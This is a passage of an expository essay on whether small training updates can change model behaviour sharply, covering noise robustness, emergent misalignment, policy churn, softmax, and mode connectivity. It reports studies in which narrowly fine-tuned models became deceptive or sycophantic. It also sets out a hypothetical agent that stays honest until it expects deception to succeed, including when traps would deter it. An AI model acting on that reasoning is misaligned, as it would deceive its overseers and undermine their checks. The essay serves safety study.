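If useful abilities lie so close to the trained weights, random changes to the weights might produce them. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 noisy copies of each model and measured the share that did at least as well as the original. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it rose from 8% to 60%.

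Noise of 0.005 is large compared with a training step. In the 4,096-wide matrix from the earlier example, a typical entry is 1/64, so the noise would be 32% of it. That is about 10,000 times the relative change in the Nemotron release, although the models differ and the comparison is rough. Even so, most noisy copies of the largest Qwen model did at least as well as the original.

The 64% can include copies that matched or beat the original only by chance, so it is not the share that really improved. Even if noise had no effect on a model's ability, scores would vary a little, and around half of the copies would match or beat the original. The evidence is stronger that large models tolerate noise that damages small ones. Gan and Isola also find that improvements above a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, become more common as models get larger.

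The copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size. Gan and Isola call the region around a large model's weights a thicket of specialists. Their method generates thousands of noisy copies, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers by vote. With a 3-billion-weight model, it answered 86.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. Some of the gain was superficial, since on 19.0% of the questions the vote only fixed the format of an answer that was already right. It corrected the answer itself on another 12.3%.

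Gan and Isola also reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. After they pretrained it on several kinds of curve, copies with noise added to their weights continued a straight line in different ways. Nearly all the noisy copies continued the line correctly when they pretrained the network only on straight lines. Noise had little effect on an untrained network. This sensitivity therefore seems to come from the variety of what a network has learned, and language models learn a very wide variety of things.

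Later in 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the search with a stricter test. They made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models at each noise level, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions, and retested those on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested copies passed. The pass rate was 87% for two models and at most 3% for ten others. On nine other behaviours, such as writing in French, answering like a pirate or repeating the last word of the input, the average pass rate was 1.3%.

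These percentages are the share of the 20 best copies that really improved. They aren't comparable with Gan and Isola's, which are the share of all copies that scored at least as high as the original. But they show that gains which hold up on new questions are uncommon outside mathematics and a few models. No noisy copy of any model passed the test for French or for the pirate.

### Robust to noise, sensitive to training

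A large random change to a model's weights can leave its behaviour much as it was, while a tiny trained change alters it, partly because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose moving the weights a distance a in one direction changes the output by 100 × a, and moving them in a second direction has no effect. A step of 0.01 in the first direction then changes the output by 1, which is more than a step of any length in the second.

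With only two directions, a random step would usually have a sizeable component in the first. If the network has a billion directions and only the first matters, a random step is spread over all of them. Its component in any one direction is typically its length divided by about 31,600, the square root of a billion. A random step of length 0.01 then changes the output by about 0.00003, and changing the output by 1 would take a random step of length about 316.

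Noise like Gan and Isola's, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, would have a total length of 158 in this network. Along the direction that matters, it would typically have no more effect than a deliberate step of length 0.005 in that direction.

Gradient descent steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss depends on this output, the gradient is large in the first direction and zero in all the others, so the whole step goes in the one direction that changes the output. The patterned update to the 4,096-wide matrix was also concentrated in one direction, which is why it had about 30 times the spectral norm of the random one. Real networks have many sensitive directions, some steeper than others, and the steepest ones differ from one behaviour to another.

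Gröger and colleagues compared trained shift vectors with random vectors of the same length. They trained the vectors to make OLMo-2 7B answer in each of 42 writing systems, such as Thai script. Starting from a checkpoint trained on 105 billion tokens, the trained vectors succeeded for 38 to 41 of the 42 systems, while the random vectors succeeded for none.

Further measurements explain the size of this gap. For the nine behaviours studied in all 18 models, a trained vector typically kept at least half of its effect when it was turned by up to 50 degrees. That range is wide enough that two different training runs could easily both produce vectors within it. A random vector would almost certainly fall outside it, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle is typically within about a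 degree of 90.

Tests that add random noise to a checkpoint are therefore weak evidence for premise 2, the claim that a small step leaves behaviour almost unchanged. A model could pass such a test with noise thousands of times larger than a training step and still change markedly at the next update. A better test would apply updates from the planned training and measure the behaviours that matter after each one. It is hard to know which behaviours to measure, because an update aimed at one kind of behaviour can change another.

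### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

The best-known example of such a side effect is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The model then gave harmful answers, including some that advocated eradicating humanity, to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical and financial advice, and in some cases with rank-one LoRA updates.

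Domingues and colleagues measured how general it is. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets, once for each combination, and tested them for eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind of conduct they compared the rate before and after fine-tuning:

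shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If the rate of misbehaviour rises from 60% to 77%, the shift is 0.425.

The average shift across all datasets and types of behaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on general tests also fell by almost 7 percentage points. Qwen may have shifted so little because most of its layers use a mechanism other than standard attention. LoRA did not modify that mechanism, so the update may have had less influence than in other models.

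Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same questions, settings and random seed but good answers instead of bad ones. The shift in these models was close to zero, so the larger shift in the original models came from the direction in which the bad answers pushed them, not from fine-tuning itself. They did not report how far the weights moved in either case, so their results are evidence of how widely the effects of a narrow update can spread, but not of how small the update can be.

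The averages hide large differences between kinds of conduct. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its shift in deception was 0.425. Shifts in advice on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers stayed below 0.18 in every model. A developer who compares checkpoints using only the eight questions from Betley and colleagues, which many researchers still rely on, can miss such changes completely. After training on insecure code, the eight models' combined rate of misaligned answers to those questions rounded to 0.00, although their average shift in discrimination was 0.18.

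In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow data and compared the training loss with the harmfulness of the models' answers to other questions. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss, with some fluctuations. The researchers also tried different learning rate schedules, hoping to find one that let a model learn the narrow task equally well and stay harmless elsewhere, but found no meaningful difference. If misalignment of this kind generally follows the loss in this way, it grows as fine-tuning proceeds, and tests at intervals have a fair chance of catching it early. In some runs, however, the loss dropped very quickly and then levelled off, which would leave less time to catch it.

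Training on good answers may not be as safe as the comparison models suggest. Zhang and colleagues made two datasets from a public chemistry forum, one with the most popular answer to each question and one with the least popular. Training on either one caused broad misalignment, though the least popular answers caused more.

The effect also varied by question. On a scale where 100 is harmless, a fine-tuned model's answers could average 73 on one question and 99 on another. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores from a model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to decide which questions to test most often, but at least half of the variation would remain unpredicted.

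## How small output changes become large changes in behaviour

A network outputs scores, and another procedure turns them into behaviour. A game-playing program usually takes the action with the highest score. A chatbot picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, perhaps thousands of times before it finishes a task. A training step could therefore change what the system does even if a developer had proved that it barely changes the scores.

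### Near ties and policy churn

A program that always takes its top-scoring option can switch options after a tiny change in the scores, but only if the top scores are nearly tied. If no score moves by more than δ, an option that leads by more than 2δ stays on top, because at worst its score falls by δ and another rises by δ. The number of choices that one training step can change therefore depends on how many of them are near ties.

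In some systems there are a great many. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, learned to play 15 Atari video games. Each agent's network estimates how much reward every available move will eventually bring, and the agent takes the move with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. To measure how much an update changes the agent's choices, the researchers calculated, for each game state:

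policy change = ½ × sum over all moves of |new probability − old probability|

For an agent that always takes the move it ranks highest, this measure is 1 in a state where that move has changed and 0 where it has not. Its average over many states is the share of those states in which the agent now takes a different move.

A single update changed the preferred move in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, an effect that Schaul and colleagues call policy churn. DoubleDQN learns from only 32 remembered moves per update, so most of the changes must have been in states that the update did not use. At around 10% per update, the preferred move in the average state changes about a million times over ten million updates. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original algorithm, how many updates it would take to change the preferred move in 10%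 of states. The median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

Near ties between moves account for part of the churn. When Schaul and colleagues switched to a learning rule that lowers the estimates of inferior moves, the best moves' leads grew and churn fell substantially. Churn also fell sharply when they froze most of the network and trained only a linear part of it, but holding the training data fixed made little difference. They conclude that churn requires noisy updates to a nonlinear network, in which every update can affect every state.

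The 10% figure does not necessarily hold for other kinds of training. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the preferred label for an average image changed about ten times over the whole of training, and preliminary results showed no large churn. This is probably because a classifier learns to score the right label far above the others, while two moves in a game can be almost equally good.

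### When churn helps and when it hurts

Atari games are nearly deterministic, so an agent whose preferred actions never changed would see little of a game unless it sometimes moved at random. Schaul and colleagues removed DoubleDQN's random moves after the first 2% of training, and it still learned well in many games because its preferred actions changed often enough for it to explore. They then had the agent act on an old copy of its network, still without random moves. The copy was refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from the agent's play, and performance collapsed in most games.

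Most of the churn was unnecessary even for exploration, since a copy refreshed every thousand updates or so kept most of the benefit. Much of it also did not affect the agent's score. Late in training on Pong, about 5% of preferences still flipped at every update, although performance had stopped changing. Many moves in these games have no effect, as when a character is already falling, and others lead to the same place by different routes. However, two routes that earn the same score may differ in ways that matter for safety, and a developer who tracks only the score will not see the change.

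Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, set out to reduce churn, which they measure on inputs outside the training batch. At each update, their method draws a second batch, compares the current network's outputs on it with those of the network one update earlier, and adds the difference to the loss as a penalty. This reduced churn, and most of the agents they tested also earned more reward. The average final return of one agent, a simulated four-legged robot with a network four times the usual width, rose from 3,014 to 4,917. The penalty didn't always help. On one maze task, penalising changes in the agent's choices lowered the score from 30 to 27, though that difference is within the noise.

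These results are consistent with churn helping exploration, because the method reduces churn without eliminating it, and the agents that learned by playing had other sources of variety. Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO, an algorithm whose agents choose actions at random according to a set of probabilities, so the problem also affects agents that don't always take the top option. Making the PPO networks larger increased the churn.

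### Softmax and temperature

A language model converts its logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax. The probability of option i is

e^(logit of i / T) / sum over all options j of e^(logit of j / T)

where T, the temperature, is often 1 or somewhat lower. Because of the exponentials, it is easy to suppose that softmax magnifies small changes. At a temperature of 1 it does the opposite. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the probabilities then move at most half as far as the logits, in any of the usual norms. In general the limit is 1/(2T), so softmax can magnify a change only if the temperature is below 0.5.

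The table shows an option with only one alternative. The option's logit is 0.1 below the alternative's before a training step and 0.1 above it afterwards.

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most probable option, so a small update can change its choice when two options are nearly tied. Developers who compare checkpoints at a temperature of 1 but release the model at a much lower one could therefore underestimate how much its answers have changed.

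Even at a temperature of 1, softmax can make steady progress look sudden. An option's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of all the other options combined. If the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 1 at every step, the option's probability rises from 0.2% to only 5% in the first three steps, then to 50% in the next three. The probability changes fastest near 50%, but the change is still spread over several steps.

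### A jump in the probability of one word

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report a more abrupt change. They fine-tuned small language models on ten hand-picked sentences, each with a correct final word and a competing close synonym. In one sentence, an orphan watches other families through a window with quiet "longing", and the competing word is "yearning". They trained all 360 million weights of SmolLM-360M and evaluated it after each of 50 steps. The probability of "longing" barely increased until the ninth step, when it went from about 0.5 to about 0.95. For another sentence, in which "purpose" competed with the less similar word "meaning", the increase was gradual from the first step.

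Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the jump to softmax. In their account, the gap between the two words' logits grew smoothly, by about 0.01 per step, and only the probability jumped. They call such jumps phantom transitions because nothing inside the network changes abruptly.

The reported figures do not support this explanation, because if the probabilities are right, the logits themselves must have jumped. For a probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.95, its log-odds must rise by ln 19, or about 2.9, so at least one logit must move by about 1.5 in that step. The paper reports that the gap changed by only 0.009, but it calculates the gap after rescaling every word's vector to length 1, so the figure does not describe the model's real logits. The softmax curve is also steepest at a probability of 0.5, so steady growth in the logits would have visibly raised the probability in the steps just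 before. In the paper's illustration of softmax acting on a smoothly growing gap, the largest step is 2.3 times the average. In the "longing" run it was 33.7 times the average, though on a score that combines the probabilities with the similarity of the words.

The size of the jump in that score is also uncertain. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni describe a rise from −0.1 to 0.95, but in the next sentence they give the jump as 0.686. Their formula limits the score to about 0.53 for this pair of words, so it cannot have reached 0.95. A jump of 0.686 doesn't fit either if the probability went from 0.5 to 0.95, because the score could then have risen by at most about 0.42.

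Prakash and Dontabhaktuni next tested whether the jumps came from changes in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. They froze the embeddings and trained only LoRA updates to the attention layers. With all weights trainable, SmolLM-360M had made sharp jumps on nine of the ten sentences and GPT-2-medium on all ten. With LoRA, neither model made any. LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped on all ten sentences both times, which they cannot explain. Pythia-70M also jumped on several sentences with its embeddings frozen.

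The jumps that persisted cannot have come from changes to the embeddings. They need not have come from softmax either, because the attention weights were still changing, as were the activations that determine the logits. The disappearance of the other jumps is only weak evidence that changes to the embeddings caused them, because LoRA also learns much more slowly at the same learning rate. On SmolLM-360M, it needed about 35 times the rate for a comparable effect. Step size clearly matters, because in the fully trained model "purpose" improved gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 but jumped at 0.00003.

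Training took one step per sentence in a fixed order. If the run followed that order from the start, its ninth step used a sentence ending in "terror", and the jump in the probability of "longing" was a side effect on an input outside the batch, as in policy churn. The jump would have been hard to notice in the average loss, because a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the loss on one sentence by 0.64 but the average over ten sentences by only 0.064.

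The study covers only ten sentences, chosen because the right word had a close competitor, and its models have at most about a billion weights. The change in behaviour is also minor, with one synonym replacing another. If a model always wrote its most probable word, its behaviour might not have changed at all, since a word with slightly more than half the probability is already the top choice.

### Small differences over a long output

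Most work by language models involves many choices, and a small chance of a difference at each one adds up. Suppose that whenever two checkpoints have written the same text so far, there is a chance d that they choose different next tokens. The chance that their outputs differ somewhere in n tokens is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If d is 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99% for 5,000. For the chance to be 1% over 1,000 tokens, d would have to be about 0.001%.

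This calculation assumes that the two checkpoints use the same random numbers when they sample. Otherwise, even two identical models would soon write different texts. With the best possible matching of random numbers, d equals the policy change as Schaul and colleagues define it. The chance of a difference can also vary from token to token. If 990 tokens are certain to match and each of the other ten has a 10% chance of differing, the average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one difference is 65%.

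Once the two checkpoints' outputs differ, their inputs differ too, because each checkpoint's input includes its own earlier output. For example, two coding assistants might behave identically until one opens a configuration file and the other opens a log. They then have different information and may fix different bugs. A developer who compares the checkpoints one token at a time on identical passages would miss everything that follows from the first difference.

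However, many differences don't matter. One checkpoint may write "large" where the other writes "big", or take a wrong turn and correct it after running a test. The Pong agent kept changing its preferences without playing any worse. If only one difference in a hundred has lasting consequences, the 63% for 1,000 tokens falls to about 1%, and the 99% for 5,000 tokens falls to about 5%. The real fraction will depend on the task. It will probably be higher for sending emails, which can't be unsent, than for editing files, where a programmer can undo a bad edit.

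Safety therefore depends on the rate of consequential differences that nobody corrects, which a developer can measure only by running whole tasks. If a new checkpoint makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, a developer needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such mistake.

### An agent that waits until it expects to succeed

An agent can also make a single choice that changes its conduct throughout a task. In the discussion of Cotra's essay, dsj used this possibility against the claim that a skilled manipulator must first pass through a clumsy stage. The scenario has four stages:

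1. The agent acquires a rough model of itself and its situation, and learns to plan for reward.
2. It becomes better at understanding and persuading people, through harmless work such as correcting misconceptions about science.
3. Its planning sometimes turns up deception as an option, but it correctly expects to be caught and so stays honest.
4. Its skill keeps growing until it judges the risk to be low, and it begins to deceive.

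A simple calculation shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose successful deception earns 1 extra unit of reward, getting caught costs 9, and honesty earns nothing extra. If p is the agent's chance of success, deception pays when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

which means when p is above 90%. An agent that always takes the better option and estimates its chance at 89.9% never deceives. At 90.1%, it deceives whenever it has the opportunity. Nothing unusual has to happen to the weights or to the agent's skill at that moment. The plan it prefers has changed because two estimates crossed, as in policy churn.

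Heavier penalties delay the switch to deception but also make it harder to catch. If the penalty for getting caught is 99, the agent waits until its chance of success is above 99%, so its first attempts will fail less than one time in a hundred. Staged opportunities to misbehave instead limit the agent's chance of success. If a fifth of all opportunities are traps, that chance never exceeds 80%, however persuasive the agent becomes, and with a penalty of 9 deception always has a negative expected return. This works only while the agent cannot tell the traps from real opportunities.

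The scenario is hypothetical. It assumes an agent that pursues reward, and dsj was unsure that training would produce one. It also assumes that the agent judges its own abilities well. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 90% when the true figure is 80% will start too early, and one attempt in five will fail. Agents that explore during training may try deception before they expect it to work. This gives trainers something to penalise, but attempts that succeed could be reinforced. If careless supervisors are easier to fool, an agent that can identify them may deceive them first, which would restore some of the early warning that the clumsy-manipulator argument relies on.

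The third stage may offer another warning. An agent that considers deception and rejects it only because it would fail is already dangerous, even though it still acts honestly. dsj suggested that researchers might detect this by examining the agent's reasoning or internal workings. Comparing the behaviour of two checkpoints would not reveal it.

### Smooth skill and all-or-nothing scores

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a task. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that abilities which seem to appear suddenly as models grow may really improve smoothly, with the suddenness coming from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. The effect follows from multiplying probabilities. If every token in an answer has to be right, and each is right with the same independent chance, the results are:

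| Chance that each token is right | Whole 10-token answer right | Whole 50-token answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If only entirely correct 50-token answers earned credit, a model's score would stay near zero until it got nine tokens in ten right, then rise sharply. Giving credit for each correct token would show steady improvement throughout. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni make the related suggestion that the gap between the logits of right and wrong answers grows continuously as models get larger, and that benchmark scores jump when the gap reaches about 1. They propose tracking the gap across models of different sizes but have not tested the idea.

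If this explanation is right for a given ability, it supports premise 2, because the underlying change was gradual and a developer could have tracked it. But the developer has to know before the jump which smooth quantity to track. That is easy for sums, where anyone can count correct digits, and harder for an ability nobody has thought to test. In the planning scenario, a smooth measure of persuasive skill would rise steadily, but a developer couldn't tell from it when the agent would start using that skill against its supervisors. The argument is also about models of different sizes, which are much further apart than two neighbouring checkpoints.

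A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because some consequences are also all-or-nothing. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate for the whole attack rises from 8% to 61%, and the network's owner cares only about the whole attack. (An agent that can retry failed steps would do better at both levels of reliability.) The smooth measure, per-step reliability, still gives useful warning. A developer who wants to keep the success rate below 10% can calculate that this limit corresponds to about 95.5% reliability per step, and can watch the model approach it long before complete attacks succeed often enough to measure.

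## Mode connectivity: equal loss and unequal behaviour

The training loss is the smooth measure that developers always have, because training computes it at every step. But two checkpoints with the same loss can behave differently. Researchers have studied pairs of trained networks by measuring the loss at points between them in weight space. They found some networks that share a loss but behave very differently on unusual inputs, and others that are far apart in weight space but compute the same function.

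### The loss barrier

Two networks with the same architecture can be blended by mixing each weight of A with the corresponding weight of B:

blend = (1 − λ) × weights of A + λ × weights of B

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line from A to B. The loss barrier is the rise in loss on the way. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition, for two networks of about equal loss:

barrier = highest loss on the line − ½ × (loss of A + loss of B)

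If the endpoint losses differ, this formula can report a barrier where there is no hump. For example, if the loss rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, the formula gives a barrier of 0.1. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by subtracting from the loss at each point an average of the two endpoint losses, weighted by the point's position on the path. This gives zero in the example.

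A network with two hidden ReLU units is enough to produce a barrier between identical functions. Let the network compute

relu(x) − relu(−x)

A small network has two hidden ReLU units. The first has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. The output is the first unit's activation minus the second's, which is 3 − 0 = 3 for an input of 3 and 0 − 3 = −3 for an input of −3, so the network returns every input unchanged. Swapping the two units changes the sign of all four weights but does not change the function. Each weight moves by 2, so the two settings are 4 apart in Euclidean distance.

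At the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Elsewhere on the line the output is (1 − 2λ)² × x, which is a quarter of the input when λ is 0.25. If the network's task is to return the inputs 1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error, both ends have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.5. The barrier is therefore 0.5, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

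Like the earlier rescaling example, this shows that two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. It also shows that the straight line between two equally good networks can pass through a useless one. Real networks have a great many equivalent copies of this kind, since the units in a single layer of ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

### Curved paths around the barrier

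In 2018 two groups independently found low-loss paths between trained networks. A trained solution with low loss is sometimes called a mode, so the existence of such a path is known as mode connectivity. For years before that, the high loss along straight lines between networks had suggested that each network sat in a separate low-loss region.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. They fixed the two trained networks as the ends of a path and added a third set of weights to bend it, starting at the midpoint of the straight line between them. At each training step they picked a random point on the path, calculated the loss there, and adjusted the third set of weights to lower that loss. The table gives the highest test error on the straight line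 and on the smooth curve they found. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 99% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

| Network and dataset | Worse of the two networks | Straight line | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
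| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

The VGG-16 curve on CIFAR-10 was only 1.55 times as long as the straight line. The method also worked on a small recurrent network that predicts the next word. Its test perplexity was 79 at both ends, rose to 616 on the straight line, and stayed at or below 84 on the curve.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry that finds the easiest route for a reaction. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks. They then moved each intermediate network to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none could slide towards an end. They kept the networks evenly spaced and added more wherever the loss rose between neighbours. For 40-layer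 DenseNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, the average test error was 5.6% at the ends of the path and 6.0% at its worst point. For the smallest network, the error rose from 21.4% to 23.6%. Barriers generally shrank as networks became wider and, especially, deeper.

Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity opens these paths, and the swapped-unit network shows how. With only two units, no path avoids the barrier. One unit has to handle positive inputs and the other negative ones, and as soon as either incoming weight reaches zero on its way to the opposite sign, nobody is covering for it. Now add a third unit whose weights are both zero:

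1. Set the third unit's incoming weight to −1. Its outgoing weight is still zero, so nothing changes.
2. Gradually move the outgoing weight of −1 from the second unit to the third. The two units respond identically, so the total stays the same.
3. The second unit is now idle. Change its incoming weight from −1 to 1.
4. Move the outgoing weight of 1 from the first unit to the second.
5. The first unit is now idle. Change its incoming weight from 1 to −1.
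6. Move the outgoing weight of −1 from the third unit to the first, and return the third unit's incoming weight to zero.

The first two units have swapped places, and the network returned its input unchanged throughout. The route is about 10.2 long, compared with 4 for the straight line.

It is uncertain how generally mode connectivity holds. *Model Merging* (2026), a review, notes that early theoretical results do not prove that low-loss regions are connected in every deep network. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that the experimental evidence still comes largely from classifiers, and reports low-loss paths for some generative models. For language models, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) joined pairs of GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. An earlier method had left a noticeable loss barrier between such models, and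 a path with bends reduced it significantly in every case.

### When the straight line is enough

Some pairs of trained networks can be joined by a straight line in weight space along which the error stays low. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images, but with different random orders and distortions. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the copies' final weights and counted the pair as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

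When the copies were trained separately from the start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small digit recogniser. This rise in error disappeared once the copies shared enough early training. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 shared steps (3% of training) were enough for ResNet-20, and 1,000 (1.5%) for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, ResNet-50 needed 20% and Inception-v3 needed 16%.

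Frankle and colleagues also tested whether the result arose because copies that split later have less time to drift apart. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, however late it came. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split.

Language models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint share far more than 20% of their training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models have much stronger straight-line connections than models trained independently, and calls the shared starting point the most important factor. This is why engineers can often average the weights of several fine-tuned models and get a working model.

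Reordering units can also remove a barrier. In the two-unit example, swapping one network's units back makes it identical to the other. *BUMP* credits Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) with doing this for independently trained networks by searching for the order of units that best aligns one network with the other. The barrier between the aligned networks could then fall to zero.

### Why a low-loss path is not a path of constant behaviour

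The loss is an average over a particular set of inputs, so it constrains what a network does only on those inputs. For example, suppose a model with two weights and two input features outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the two features always have the same value in the training data, and the right output is that value, then every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. This includes (1, 0), which uses only the first feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the second.

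The loss has no barrier along the straight line between these two settings. But on an unusual input where the features disagree, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output goes from 1 at one end to −1 at the other. A developer who tracked only the loss along this line would not see this reversal.

Behaviour can differ on ordinary test inputs too. Draxler and colleagues found that in the deeper architectures, no two trained classifiers shared more than 70% of their mistakes. If two networks each misclassify 5.6% of 10,000 test images, each makes 560 mistakes, at least 168 of which the other does not make. So on at least 336 images, one network is right and the other is wrong. All of those answers have to change along the path between the networks, though the error rate never rises above about 6%.

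Garipov and colleagues found that behaviour begins to change close to the ends of the curve. They averaged the predictions of one end network with those of a second network further along the curve, which helps when the two networks make different mistakes. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was about 10% of the way along. At 40%, the pair did as well as the two independently trained end networks averaged together.

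They also describe a less natural path that shows how accuracy can mislead. The weights of a plain ReLU network can be shrunk towards zero in such a way that every logit shrinks by the same factor. The order of the options, and therefore every predicted label, stays the same until the weights reach zero. The weights of the second network can then grow from zero in the same way. Accuracy is never lower than that of the worse network, except at zero itself. But every input on which the two networks disagree changes label at that single point, where all the logits are tied. This path can be detected from the loss, which rises substantially as the network becomes less confident, but not from accuracy alone.

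### Networks that rely on different cues

The two-feature model has a counterpart in real image classifiers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, and the box's position indicated the correct class. A network can then classify an image using either the object or the box, and networks tend to use the box because it is easier. To find out which cue a network used, the researchers tested it on images with the box removed, with the box moved to a random position, and with the box left in place but the picture replaced by one from another class.

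Researchers trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without, then looked for low-loss paths between the two groups. Straight paths had loss barriers, even after the researchers reordered the units, but simple curved paths did not. A network that depends on the box can therefore change into one that ignores it without a noticeable rise in loss, although the two respond in opposite ways when the box is in the wrong place.

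Their fine-tuning experiment shows how much an ordinary test can miss. They started from networks trained on images of which 60% had boxes, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method of their own, which adds two terms to the loss. One term raises the loss along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights until there is a barrier. The other makes the internal activations for each category similar with and without the box. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box and not the picture, so a lower score is better.

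| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box moved at random | Picture replaced, box kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| With the two extra terms | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

On images without boxes, the three methods are within two percentage points, with ordinary fine-tuning slightly ahead. When the box is in a random place, ordinary fine-tuning is behind by about 50 points at the medium learning rate and 56 at the small one. A developer who fine-tuned a network to remove an unwanted behaviour, and then tested it only on clean data, would have picked ordinary fine-tuning even though it left the behaviour in place.

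Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks, even after reordering their neurons, the networks must rely on different cues. They prove this only for a simplified case, though their experiments support it. They acknowledge that networks relying on different cues can still be connected by such a line, as happens in the two-feature model. A barrier between two checkpoints would therefore be a good reason to look for a change in behaviour, but finding no barrier is only weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

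*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) reports a similar pattern in text classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another. A model can often get this right by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". A diagnostic test called HANS consists of pairs like this.

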